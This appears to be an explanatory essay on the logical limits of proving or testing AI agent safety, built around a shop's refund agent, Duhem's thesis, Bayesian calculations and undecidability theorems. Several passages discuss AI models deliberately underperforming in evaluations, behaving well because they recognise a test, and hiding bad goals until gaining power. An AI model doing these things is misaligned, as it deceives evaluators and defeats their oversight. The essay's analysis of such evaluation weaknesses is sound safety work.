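# Whether Formal Verification or Bounded Testing Can Give Deductive Safety Guarantees for AI Systems

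## What a deductive guarantee is and what a claim about deployment requires

Formal verification mathematically proves that a model of a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Bounded testing checks a finite number of cases, or every case up to a stated size. Software engineers developed both methods for conventional programs, whose rules are written by people. Machine-learning systems instead get their behaviour from training, and people now let them send messages, change records and move money. Whether proof or testing can guarantee that such a system will be safe in use depends partly on what provers and test suites can handle, and partly on the logical question of what a guarantee is and what it requires.

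### The refund agent

An online shop might let a language-model agent handle returns. Such an agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses actions as well as words. The shop's agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order with one software tool and issues a refund with another. The owners' safety claim is that no order is ever refunded for more than its price.

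Researchers already study agents much like it. The test agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) handles refund requests for an online retailer under eight rules, one of which is to refund exactly the amount that an eligibility check authorised. The owners' claim is about as simple as a safety claim gets, because it concerns one number and doesn't require a definition of "harm" or "deception". Any difficulties with this claim will also arise with more ambitious ones.

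### Valid and sound arguments

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that they support. In a deductive argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives the standard example: Socrates is a man and all men are mortal, so Socrates is mortal. In an inductive argument, the premises make the conclusion only likely. For example, most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so he eats olives. The article then disputes this division. Some textbooks classify an argument by what the arguer intends, so the same words can be deductive when one person says them and inductive when another does. The article proposes dropping the labels and asking how well the premises support the conclusion. Little is lost by doing this for safety claims, because one can still ask of each step whether its premises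 could be true while its conclusion is false.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. A shop could make a similar argument without noticing the problem. Suppose that every refund needs a manager's signature and that managers never sign for more than the price. It follows that no refund exceeds the price. If one careless manager signs for more, the argument is unsound, though still valid. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, and the agent may behave perfectly for reasons that nobody has managed to state.

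A deductive guarantee is a conclusion that cannot be false if the stated premises are true, and it gives no assurance if any of them is false.

Now suppose that the shop runs 10,000 practice conversations and finds no excessive refund. Concluding that the next real customer won't get one either is an inductive step, and David Hume gave the classic account of what such a step lacks in 1739. As Henderson reconstructs it in *The Problem of Induction*, the step relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume argued that nothing can support this principle. Pure reasoning cannot, because denying the principle involves no contradiction. We can conceive of a loaf that looks like all the others but poisons the eater. Experience cannot support it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. In reply, Kant held that reason can establish some truths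 about the world without observation, and others hold that pure reasoning can at least show that the conclusion of an inductive inference is probable.

The shop can make its argument valid by adding the premise that real conversations will go as the practice ones did. This premise is an inductive assumption, meaning that it goes beyond what anyone has observed or proved. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2017) recommends routinely adding such premises. He reasons that if the premises of a step only suggest its conclusion, some assumption must be missing, and whoever can state it should add it. For example, an engineer who has dealt with every hazard on a list cannot yet conclude that the system is safe. If the engineer adds the premise that the list is complete, the conclusion follows, and reviewers know which premise to question.

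The shop's added premise has to cover the deployment distribution, which is the set of inputs and circumstances that a system encounters in use, with their frequencies. For the refund agent, that includes the mix of honest and dishonest customers, the languages they write in, the share of orders with several part-refunds, and the afternoons when the order database is slow. Any difference between those conditions and the conditions of testing or training is a distribution shift. Part of the deployment distribution lies in the future, and the system can alter it. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, observed that installing a new system nearly always changes its surroundings, and that changes in human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, customers who learn that a machine decides on refunds may start to write differently.

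An argument can be deductive even if its conclusion contains "probably". If it has rained every day this month, and if rain on every day so far means that it will probably rain today, then it certainly follows that it will probably rain today. A statistician can likewise deduce that, if the practice conversations are a random draw from the deployment distribution, a low failure count supports a stated upper limit on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence. This conclusion is weaker than the owners' "no order ever" because it only limits the failure rate, and it rests on the inductive assumption that the draw is random.

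### What the software can see

The owners care about money in customers' accounts, but the software has no access to those accounts and only reads records and sends instructions. Jackson built his account of specifications on this separation. He defines a requirement as a condition on the world where the machine will operate, such as that the lift should come to a floor when someone presses the button there. A specification is a condition on the events that the machine and the world share, such as those at the motor switch and the floor sensors. Facts about the environment must connect the two. In his example, a rising lift car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. He writes the relation as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that one can deduce the requirement R from the environment assertions E and the specification S with no further knowledge of the environment.

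For the refund agent, R might be that the refunds a customer receives on an order never add up to more than the price the customer paid. S could then be a rule for the software: send an instruction to refund an amount only if that amount plus the refunds already on record for the order comes to no more than the recorded price, and add the amount to the record at once. E has to contain at least four facts:

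- the recorded price is what the customer paid;
- nobody alters the record of refunds;
- the payment service pays each instruction once, in the stated amount;
- no refund reaches the customer by another route.

The recorded total starts at zero, and no instruction can take it above the recorded price, so it never exceeds that price, however many refunds there are. Given the facts in E, the customer receives no more than the recorded total, and the recorded price is the true one, so R follows. The proof does not depend on what the customer says, so it holds for every conversation, including untested ones.

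A small change to S could let a customer receive more than the price of an order. Suppose S requires the software to compare each refund with the price separately, ignoring earlier refunds. Two refunds of $60 on a $100 order would both pass, and the customer would receive $120 even though the software met its specification. The owners' original sentence, about "a refund above its price", fits this faulty rule at least as well as the correct one.

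### Rushby's four claims

Assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system will do what people want from it and cause no harm. Rushby divides it into four claims, which look like this for the refund agent:

1. The requirements match the customer's intent. Here the "customer" is the shop, and a cap on total refunds has to be what its owners meant.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly. The four facts about records and payments hold, and go on holding.
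3. Given the assumptions, the specification satisfies the requirements. This is the short deduction above.
4. Given the assumptions, the implementation satisfies the specification. The program that actually runs does add up earlier refunds before it sends a new one.

Engineers use "validation" for the work on intent and assumptions, and "verification" for the work on specification and implementation. Rushby separates the two because verification compares documents with one another. Requirements, specifications and program code can all be written formally, and whether one formal text satisfies another is a mathematical question. Attempting a proof would expose the $120 refund failure, because R does not follow from the faulty rule. Proof can also expose subtler faults in the code, such as two requests on the same order arriving together and each reading a total of zero before either has updated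 it.

Rushby, in *Logic and Epistemology*, describes the traditional goal of formal verification as the rather narrow one of showing that one system description satisfies another. Even here, the proof doesn't establish that the description matches the program as it runs, with its compiler, operating system and hardware, or that the proving tool can be trusted. For the refund agent, the difficulty of the proof also depends on what counts as the "implementation". If the specification applies to the language model itself, a prover has to reason about a network whose rules nobody wrote, whereas checking a small conventional program between the model and the payment tool is much more like ordinary software verification.

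Calculation alone can't check a formal text against what people intend, because intent is in people's heads and in the habits of institutions. For example, it may be unclear whether a price includes postage, or whether a shop that refunds a late parcel in full and adds $10 as an apology has broken its rule or done what the owners wanted. Jackson singles out "sale" and "payment" as words that mean different things to different speakers, and to the same speaker at different times. Translating a rule into a formal condition can also introduce errors. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a retail rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or to "an existing gift card", but the paper's English paraphrase of the formal condition omits the word "existing". The formula may well be stricter than its paraphrase, but if it is not, a refund to a stranger's gift card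 would satisfy it.

A proof takes its assumptions as given, so support for them must come from evidence about the world. The refund check in *LedgerAgent* (2026), for example, depends on the payment history being correct. In the paper's worked example, a customer returns goods worth $989.70 and the model proposes to refund a Mastercard. The check blocks the call because the order's payment history shows that the customer paid with a gift card, and the agent then sends the refund to the gift card. If the payment history had been wrong, the refund would have gone to the wrong place even though the check worked as designed.

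A system with a real proof illustrates all four claims. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) placed a checker between language-model agents and their tools, with policies written in Lean, a programming language that also supports machine-checked proofs. They proved that the checker allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. They state that the agent cannot cause a change the policy denies, provided that the checker's observations reflect the true state of the shop's systems and that every consequential call goes through the checker. The guarantee is also relative to a policy that people reviewed by hand.

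They then tried it with five models on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Agents without the checker carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, while agents with it carried out none. The researchers also had a language model judge the episodes against the original plain-language policy. It flagged 9.7 per cent of episodes without the checker and 5.6 per cent with it. The second figure is rough, because the judge is fallible and was one of the five models under test. But the formal policy covers only the part of the plain-language policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, so some of the episodes flagged with the checker in place may be real breaches that the theorem does not cover.

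### The strong and the weak question

Safety engineers combine such different kinds of evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The setting is part of the established definition, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as "for a given application in a given operating environment". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) keeps this restriction for AI, with the wording "a given context of operation". A claim that the refund agent is safe is therefore a claim about its use in a particular shop, with that shop's records, staff and customers.

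One can therefore ask for a guarantee in two ways. The strong question is whether anything can prove that the deployed agent will never refund more than an order's price. The conclusion must be unconditional, and the proof may rely on logic, mathematics and past observations, but not on assumptions about the future.

The weak form of the question is whether anything can prove the same claim given a list of assumptions. Without limits on the assumptions, this is too easy, because anyone can assume that the agent never overpays and deduce that it never overpays. The question is worth asking only if the assumptions are much weaker than the claim, and if someone can examine each one separately and find reasons to believe it. Whether the list is complete also matters because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem argued about experiments, a prediction depends on more assumptions than the one being tested.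 For the refund agent, the list starts with the four facts about records and payments. How much longer it must be depends on what anyone can prove about a system in which a language model chooses the calls.

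## Duhem's thesis and what it means for a safety test

Suppose a practice conversation with the refund agent is reported as ending with $120 refunded on a $100 order. The agent may be unsafe, but someone may also have entered the wrong price in the practice database, or the scoring program may have counted one refund twice. In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that physicists face the same uncertainty whenever an experiment contradicts a prediction.

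### Foucault's experiment on light

Newton, Laplace and Biot held that light consists of tiny projectiles, while Huygens, Young and Fresnel held that it consists of waves in a medium called the ether. Light should travel faster in water than in air if the projectile theory is right, and more slowly if the wave theory is right. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror, which produced one colourless and one greenish spot of light. The greenish spot lay to the right of the colourless one, which indicated that light was slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, thought such a result would settle the matter in favour of waves.

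Duhem replied that the assumption that light consists of projectiles does not by itself imply that light travels faster in water. The derivation also needs Newton's assumptions about how air and water attract and repel the projectiles. Foucault's result shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Duhem believed that physicists could have kept the projectiles and built an optics that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the effort.

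Write H for the hypothesis under test and O for the predicted observation. A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions, meaning the other premises that one needs to draw the prediction from H. The argument then runs:

- If H, A₁, … and Aₙ are all true, O occurs.
- O does not occur.
- Therefore H, A₁, … and Aₙ are not all true.

This is valid. But "H is false" follows only if every auxiliary assumption is true, and the experiment alone does not establish that.

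*The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) recounts two cases from astronomy that looked alike at first but turned out differently. Uranus strayed from the orbit calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and Leverrier blamed an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place. Mercury's orbit also turned faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about 41 seconds of arc (a little over a hundredth of a degree) per century. Leverrier again postulated an unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. In this case Newton's theory was at fault. Einstein's general relativity, proposed in 1915 to replace it, gives an extra turn of 42.89 seconds per century, well within the error of the measurements.

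Duhem compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who has to work out the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. The refund agent's owners can separately test the conventional program that adds up earlier refunds, as a watchmaker would, but they are in the doctor's position with the language model because it has no separate refund component that they could remove and test.

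In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the chapter that contains the argument, Duhem restricts it to physics. He thought a physiologist can cut a nerve and observe directly whether the limb still moves. But he added that this difference is "of little importance" from the standpoint of logic, because a physiologist who reads a thermometer trusts the physics behind it. People who test AI systems depend on instruments at least as much. They learn what an agent did from logs, simulated customers and scoring programs, and each of these can be wrong.

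### Quine's extension and Grünbaum's objection

In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to every statement, including those of mathematics and logic. He held that only science as a whole can be tested against experience, and wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we change enough other statements.

Gillies finds Quine's claim less plausible than Duhem's. Adams and Leverrier used many assumptions to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but they did not assume that bees make honey from nectar. Gillies also thinks that some laws can be refuted almost directly. If enough observed positions of a planet fit no suitable ellipse, Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses is false. Similarly, one real overpayment refutes the shop's claim that no order is ever refunded for more than its price. The remaining doubt is whether the reported overpayment was real.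 That depends on a fairly short list of assumptions about prices, logs and scoring, whereas nobody could finish the list if Quine were right about the size of the group.

According to the philosopher Ariew, Adolf Grünbaum attacked "Duhem's thesis" as both false and a non sequitur. If H and A are not both true, that does not guarantee that anyone can find new assumptions which, combined with H, would imply what actually happened. To clear the agent after the $120 report, a developer needs a specific fault in the test that would have produced this report even if the agent were safe. If the price, the payment log and the scoring program all prove correct on inspection, there may be no such fault.

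Duhem's defenders answer that he never claimed a hypothesis can always be saved by adjusting something else. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that this doesn't follow from the thesis that no experiment conclusively refutes an isolated hypothesis. Ariew thinks that some of the versions critics attack fit Quine better. Duhem also held that "good sense" guides scientists where logic leaves a choice open. Biot had defended the projectile theory for years by adding and altering assumptions, and he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not compel him to, but Duhem thought holding out longer would have been unreasonable. Cassini (2015) goes further and defends crucial experiments, in the limited sense that they can confirm one theory and disconfirm its rivals without giving sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them.

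### How to divide the blame

"Good sense" is a name for the ability to blame the right assumption, not an explanation of it. Bayesian philosophers have tried to explain this ability with probabilities. They represent a scientist's confidence in each hypothesis as a number between 0 and 1 and calculate how that number should change after an observation.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applies this to a nineteenth-century difficulty with the moon. The moon appeared to be speeding up very slowly, and after Adams corrected a mathematical error of Laplace's, Newton's theory no longer accounted for the full effect. The calculation also relied on the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too weak to matter. Dorling gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. He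 also supposes that only 2 per cent of the belief in rival theories went to ones that would produce such an effect. After the failed prediction, the theory's probability falls only to about 0.897, while the auxiliary assumption's falls to about 0.003.

Dorling shows that the auxiliary assumption would have lost more probability than Newton's theory even if it had started out more probable. If it starts at 0.99, above the theory, it still falls to 0.165, while the theory falls only to 0.75. The theory is protected mainly because nearly all its serious rivals had the same trouble with the moon. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall. Rival theories could easily explain why living standards rose instead, so the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory. A failed safety test is closer to Marx's case, because a failure is very likely under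 the rival hypothesis that the agent is unsafe.

Michael Strevens (2001) gave a Bayesian analysis of the case where an observation matters to a hypothesis only because it refutes the combination of the hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions. Suppose that the refund agent is safe with probability 0.8, that the test set-up is sound with probability 0.9, and that the two are independent. Learning only that they are not both true, which had a probability of 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, lowers the probability that the agent is safe to 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, and the probability that the set-up is sound to 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64. In this example, the less probable of the two loses more probability.

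These calculations need starting probabilities. In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), Elliott Sober objects that many of these, such as the probability of Newton's theory given that there are seven planets, have no objective basis. If a starting probability is only one person's opinion, the calculation gives nobody else a reason to divide the blame the same way. Sober therefore uses only likelihoods, meaning the probability of the observation given each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary assumption.

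Sober's example is a patient who takes a tuberculosis test with a kit from one of two companies. The first company's kit gives a positive result for 997 in 1,000 people with the disease and 2 in 1,000 without it. The second company's figures are 990 and 5. A positive result strongly favours tuberculosis with either kit, by about 500 to 1 with the first and 200 to 1 with the second. But which kit the result favours depends on whether the patient has the disease. The same result thus bears differently on the hypothesis (that the patient has tuberculosis) and the auxiliary assumption (about which kit was used), so Sober rejects the blanket claim that evidence can't do this.

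The example is reassuring partly because both kits work. Each company had tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to. To do the same for an AI test, testers would need a large collection of agents known to be safe or unsafe in the relevant way, which they rarely have. They also have to allow for a test whose result is unrelated to safety, a possibility that Sober's table leaves out.

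Dethier, in *How to do things with theory*, questions whether auxiliary assumptions have to be true. Eighteenth-century physicists tested Newton's theory of gravity with pendulums, using the equation a = 4π²l/T² to calculate the acceleration a from the pendulum's length l and period T. The equation is strictly false because it ignores the width of the swing, but it is accurate enough for narrow swings, so the experimenters kept the swings narrow. Biologists likewise test for natural selection by comparing a real population with a model population that is infinitely large and free of selection. The test works because the model is false of populations under selection. Dethier concludes that auxiliary assumptions are usually tools, and that scientists should ask whether a tool is reliable for the task.

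Much of this carries over to AI tests. A tester can use simulated customers without pretending they are real, as long as they bring out excessive refunds about as often as real customers would. Dethier also explains that a tool can be checked separately from the hypothesis, either by using it for the same task in another setting or by doing the same task with a different tool. For example, the shop can have people re-score a sample of conversations by hand. But if "reliable" means giving the right answer with a high enough probability, as he proposes, then a reliable tool supports only a probable conclusion. The tool also has to be reliable in the setting where it is used, since a thermometer that works in the garden would be useless on the surface of the sun.

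### Why a pass establishes less than a failure

A failed test at least establishes that something in the group is false, but a passed test does not establish even that much about the agent or the set-up. Concluding that an agent is safe because a safe agent would pass and this one did is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An unsafe agent will pass if no practice customer asks for two part-refunds on one order, and any agent will pass if the scoring program approves everything.

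The argument becomes valid if the tester starts instead from the premise that an unsafe agent would have failed the test. This is Duhem's schema again, with "the agent is unsafe" in place of H. If the agent is unsafe and the auxiliary assumptions are true, it fails. It did not fail, so either the agent is safe or at least one auxiliary assumption is false.

This second argument needs stronger assumptions than the first. The tester can predict that a safe agent will pass by assuming little more than that the practice shop works and the scoring program raises no false alarms. Predicting that an unsafe agent will fail also requires assuming that the practice conversations bring out whatever is wrong with the agent and that the scoring program detects it.

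Duhem also denied that a supposedly crucial experiment could prove the theory that survives it. Even if Foucault had refuted the projectile theory, he would not have proved the wave theory, because physicists can never be sure that they have thought of every alternative. Maxwell later showed that light could equally be an electrical disturbance. Similarly, a tester who rules out every fault on a list has not proved that the agent is safe, because it may have a fault that nobody listed.

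### The assumptions behind an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines evaluations for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or designing biological weapons. The evaluators first list the ways in which a model could cause harm. Since they can't let it carry out an attack, they design safer substitutes, called proxy tasks, and try to get the model to do them. Failure at these tasks supports the claim that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities only if the first three assumptions below hold. The paper's list is explicitly not exhaustive, and two more assumptions belong on it.

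1. The evaluators have considered every relevant threat. For the refund agent, this includes part-refunds, duplicated requests and anything a dishonest customer might invent.
2. The proxy tasks are valid, so that a model which fails at a proxy could not succeed at the real thing. If it can cause the harm by some unexpected route that doesn't require the proxy skill, its failure at the proxy is no reassurance.
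3. The evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities, which is called adequate elicitation. They might miss some because they prompted the model badly or gave it poor tools, or because it deliberately underperformed.
4. The scorer is correct. It records a dangerous action when there is one, and an agent can't get a good score by other means, such as reaching systems outside the test.
5. The system in use is the one that the evaluators tested, with the same model, instructions and tools.

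Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the first three when the concern is misuse by people, since experts can study what criminals would try. They are much more doubtful about a model that causes harm on its own initiative, because it might find threats that people overlook and exploit them without needing the tested skills. They also think it is unclear how anyone could currently show that elicitation was complete.

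Developers also use evaluations to forecast what the next model will be able to do. They look for precursor capabilities, which are simpler abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this use. Three apply earlier assumptions to future threats and to precursors. The other four are that the dangerous capability requires the precursor, that the gap in computing power between the two is large enough for evaluators to notice the precursor in time, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart consider the first two of these four impossible to justify rigorously at present. They propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend such assumptions, and halt development where the defence is inadequate.

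### A worked example

To calculate the effect of a doubtful set-up, suppose, as before, that the refund agent is safe with probability 0.8 and the test set-up is sound with probability 0.9, independently. If the set-up is sound, a safe agent passes with probability 0.99 and an unsafe one with probability 0.1. If it is unsound, either kind passes with probability 0.7. These numbers are invented, and other choices would change the results but not the method. The last column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance of a pass, then divided by the sum of these products, 0.8008.

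| Case | Before the test | Chance of a pass | Product | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe agent, sound set-up | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.7128 | 0.8901 |
| Unsafe agent, sound set-up | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.0180 | 0.0225 |
| Safe agent, unsound set-up | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.0560 | 0.0699 |
| Unsafe agent, unsound set-up | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.0140 | 0.0175 |

One pass raises the probability that the agent is safe from 0.8 to 0.96. Of the remaining 0.04 probability that it is unsafe, 44 per cent lies in cases where the test set-up is unsound, up from 10 per cent before the test. After a pass, the owners should therefore spend more of their effort checking the test itself.

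The 0.96 is a weighted average of two probabilities. A pass would raise the probability of safety to 0.975 if the set-up were sound, and leave it at 0.8 if the set-up were unsound. Dethier similarly writes the confidence that an instrument reading justifies as an average weighted by the chance that the instrument is reliable.

A failure would have changed the probabilities much more. The probability that the agent is safe would have fallen from 0.8 to 0.16, but the probability that the set-up is sound only from 0.9 to 0.85. The failure would count mostly against the agent because a sound set-up rarely fails a safe agent.

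Further passes reduce the risk, provided that the runs are independent given the state of the agent and the set-up. With these numbers, ten passes in a row bring the risk below 0.1 per cent. An unsound set-up fails three agents in ten for no good reason, so many passes in a row are evidence that the set-up is sound.

The result is different if an unsound set-up passes every agent, while a sound one always passes a safe agent and passes an unsafe one with probability 0.1. Repeated passes are then strong evidence against an unsafe agent in a sound set-up, but no evidence against an unsafe agent in an unsound one. The probability that the agent is unsafe is about 2.5 per cent after three passes, and further passes can only lower it towards 0.02/(0.72 + 0.08 + 0.02), or about 2.4 per cent.

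The owners can get below this limit only by testing the set-up in some other way, such as running a deliberately faulty agent through it. In the second version of the example, an unsound set-up would pass that agent, so if the faulty agent fails even once, the set-up must be sound. Further passes by the real agent can then bring the risk as close to zero as the owners like. Real set-ups aren't simply sound or unsound, however, because one that catches a crude planted fault may miss a subtle one.

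The limit of 2.4 per cent also assumes that the soundness of the set-up is independent of the agent's safety, and this assumption can be dangerously wrong. An unsafe model may behave well because it recognises that it is probably being tested, which makes the set-up unsound for that model. If the set-up is unsound for half of all unsafe agents but still for only a tenth of safe ones, the limit rises to 0.1/(0.72 + 0.08 + 0.1), or about 11 per cent.

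### Does underdetermination make alignment impossible?

The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a far more pessimistic conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a *Scientific American* opinion article about a proof he published in the journal *AI & Society*. He calls alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, "a fool's errand".

Arvan argues that users can type practically anything into a language model and put it into practically any situation, so the number of functions the model could have learned is effectively infinite. Tests cover only a tiny part of these situations, and no safety test has covered a model that holds power over humanity. Arvan compares the function "tell humans the truth" with the function of telling the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lying. All observations before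 that date fit both equally well. He concludes that researchers can't find out which function a model has learned until it is too late, and that studying its inner workings doesn't help, because that evidence also comes from a small sample of situations.

This is called underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. The date in his example has passed, but a future date can always replace it. The argument shows that tests can't give a deductive guarantee, because "the model passed every test" is consistent with "the model will lie next year."

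Arvan goes further and argues that nobody can reliably align a model. But the same reasoning would condemn all engineering. Every observation of a bridge so far fits the hypothesis that it carries traffic safely, and also the hypothesis that it does so until some day in 2031 and then collapses. The same is true of aircraft and medicines. People still have good reason to cross the bridge. There may be infinitely many hypotheses on which it collapses, but their total probability can still be small. A half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to only one, and scaling down every term makes the total as small as one likes. To show that alignment is unreliable, Arvan needs a reason beyond underdetermination to think that the bad hypotheses are probable.

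He also argues that language models can reason strategically, and that the best strategy for a model with bad goals is to hide them until it has power. Steel has no goals to hide, and engineers have well-tested theories of why it fails. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model has learned, so the comparison with bridges rebuts his general argument but doesn't rebut this one. But finding out whether models have such goals, and how well they can hide them, requires experiments, because a proof about infinitely many functions can't settle either question.

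How worrying the argument is also depends on how the AI system is used. Dethier distinguishes concluding that the next swan will be white from concluding that all swans are white. Someone who passes the same pond every day has good reason to believe the first, but needs much stronger background assumptions to believe the second. Predicting how a shop's agent will handle next week's refunds is like predicting that the next swan will be white, if the shop has tested the agent under similar conditions. A model controlling critical infrastructure for the first time would face conditions that nobody has sampled. Instead of alignment, Arvan recommends the policing, deterrence and social incentives we use with people. But confidence that these would work on a powerful AI system also rests on extrapolation from limited evidence, so the same objection applies to his proposal.

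### Systems that change after the test

Even the modest conclusion about the next swan assumes that swans stay much the same while someone counts them. Astronomers could infer laws from centuries of observations because the planets kept behaving the same way. But developers keep replacing AI models and the software around them. By the time researchers have established a regularity in one model, its users may have moved on to another, so a safety finding would be useful only for a limited time. The problem gets worse if AI systems do more of the development work themselves, because the systems under study would then affect how fast they change.

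This is a good reason to doubt that test results carry over from one version to the next, but it does not show that induction fails for AI systems in general. A model with fixed parameters is in one respect more stable than a swan, and the shop's owners may be able to keep using the version they tested and check that it hasn't changed. They have less control if an outside company runs the model and updates it without notice, or if the agent stores memories of earlier conversations. Dishonest customers will also learn from one another even if the software stays the same.

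Suppose the agent has passed its one test in the first version of the worked example, so it is safe with probability 0.96. Suppose also that there is now a one-in-four chance that the supplier has replaced the model, and that the old test has no bearing on the new model, which is safe with the original probability of 0.8. The owners' confidence should then fall to 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.92. They lose a quarter of the confidence they gained from the test, although nobody has seen the agent do anything wrong. They can recover the loss by repeating the test after each change, as long as the test set-up is still sound for the new model.

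## Theorems on what no verifier can certify

If a program could read any agent and always report correctly whether it will ever overpay, the refund agent's owners would not need tests. Computability theory, the study of what algorithms can do, rules out such a program. Three 2026 preprints, none peer-reviewed, use this and related results to argue for wider limits on verifying AI. Parts of their arguments are sound, but some of their conclusions don't follow.

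### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never refunds more than an order's price" is semantic and non-trivial. "Has fewer than 1,000 lines" isn't semantic, because two programs of different lengths can behave identically.

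The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program, runs forever if that program would stop when given its own text, and stops otherwise. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is impossible.

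Now suppose someone has a perfect overpayment checker. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, they could write a refund agent that responds to every customer message in two steps:

1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Refund $120 on a $100 order.

The agent overpays if and only if M stops, because it can't reach the second step until then. The checker's verdict on this agent would therefore reveal whether M stops on w. Since this would work for every M and w, the checker would solve the halting problem, so a perfect checker can't exist. The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property, with a suitable program in place of the overpayment.

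The theorem still allows a proof that one particular program is safe. It takes one line to prove that an agent never overpays if it refuses every refund. The theorem also allows a checker that is always right when it answers "safe", as long as it may sometimes answer "don't know". Developers can then write programs that the checker can handle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar approach in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argue that developers can build aligned systems from a finite set of operations proved to be aligned. This works only if combining the operations preserves the property. For example, two partial refunds can each be within the cap but exceed it together.

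Machines with finite memory are also exempt from the theorem in principle. Such a machine has finitely many states, so on any input it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, and an observer with enough time could wait to see which. But 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, the number of possible 1,000-piece messages has about 4,700 digits.

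Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude from theorems of this kind that 100 per cent guarantees of security are impossible. Their conclusion holds for a procedure that must judge every program, but it doesn't follow for a single system. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts even the general claim for some traits, because he finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an algorithm could decide if an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral.

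### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, considers a procedure that examines a neural network and returns "aligned" or "unaligned". The paper assumes that some formal definition gives each network an alignment score, and asks for three properties:

- **Soundness:** the procedure never certifies a network whose score is below a stated threshold.
- **Generality:** it certifies every network that meets the threshold, and the certificate covers all possible inputs.
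- **Tractability:** its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the network, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size.

Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of soundness, generality and tractability, but not all three. A sound and general procedure for simple networks could divide the inputs into regions where the network's output follows a linear formula and check each region, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth. A general and tractable procedure could use a learned score to predict human approval, but the score is sometimes wrong. For soundness and tractability, Agarwal suggests restricting the inputs to a bounded set. The problem is NP-complete even then, so no known method is always fast. A procedure can still be sound and tractable if it rejects every network or, more usefully, accepts only those it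 can quickly prove safe.

The best argument against having all three properties comes from computational complexity. A procedure that is both sound and general always gives the right verdict. For simple networks, it would have to solve an NP-complete problem, which it can't do in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Researchers have proved that language models can simulate any program if they can write out unlimited reasoning before they answer, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can always be right about such models, however long it runs. Real models have limited memory and write limited answers, so this second result applies to an idealisation of them.

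This argument is enough to establish the trilemma, but Agarwal adds two more. One starts from the fact that swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's internal activity but none of its outputs. Agarwal assumes that two networks with identical outputs on every input can differ in alignment. He argues that a sound procedure must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

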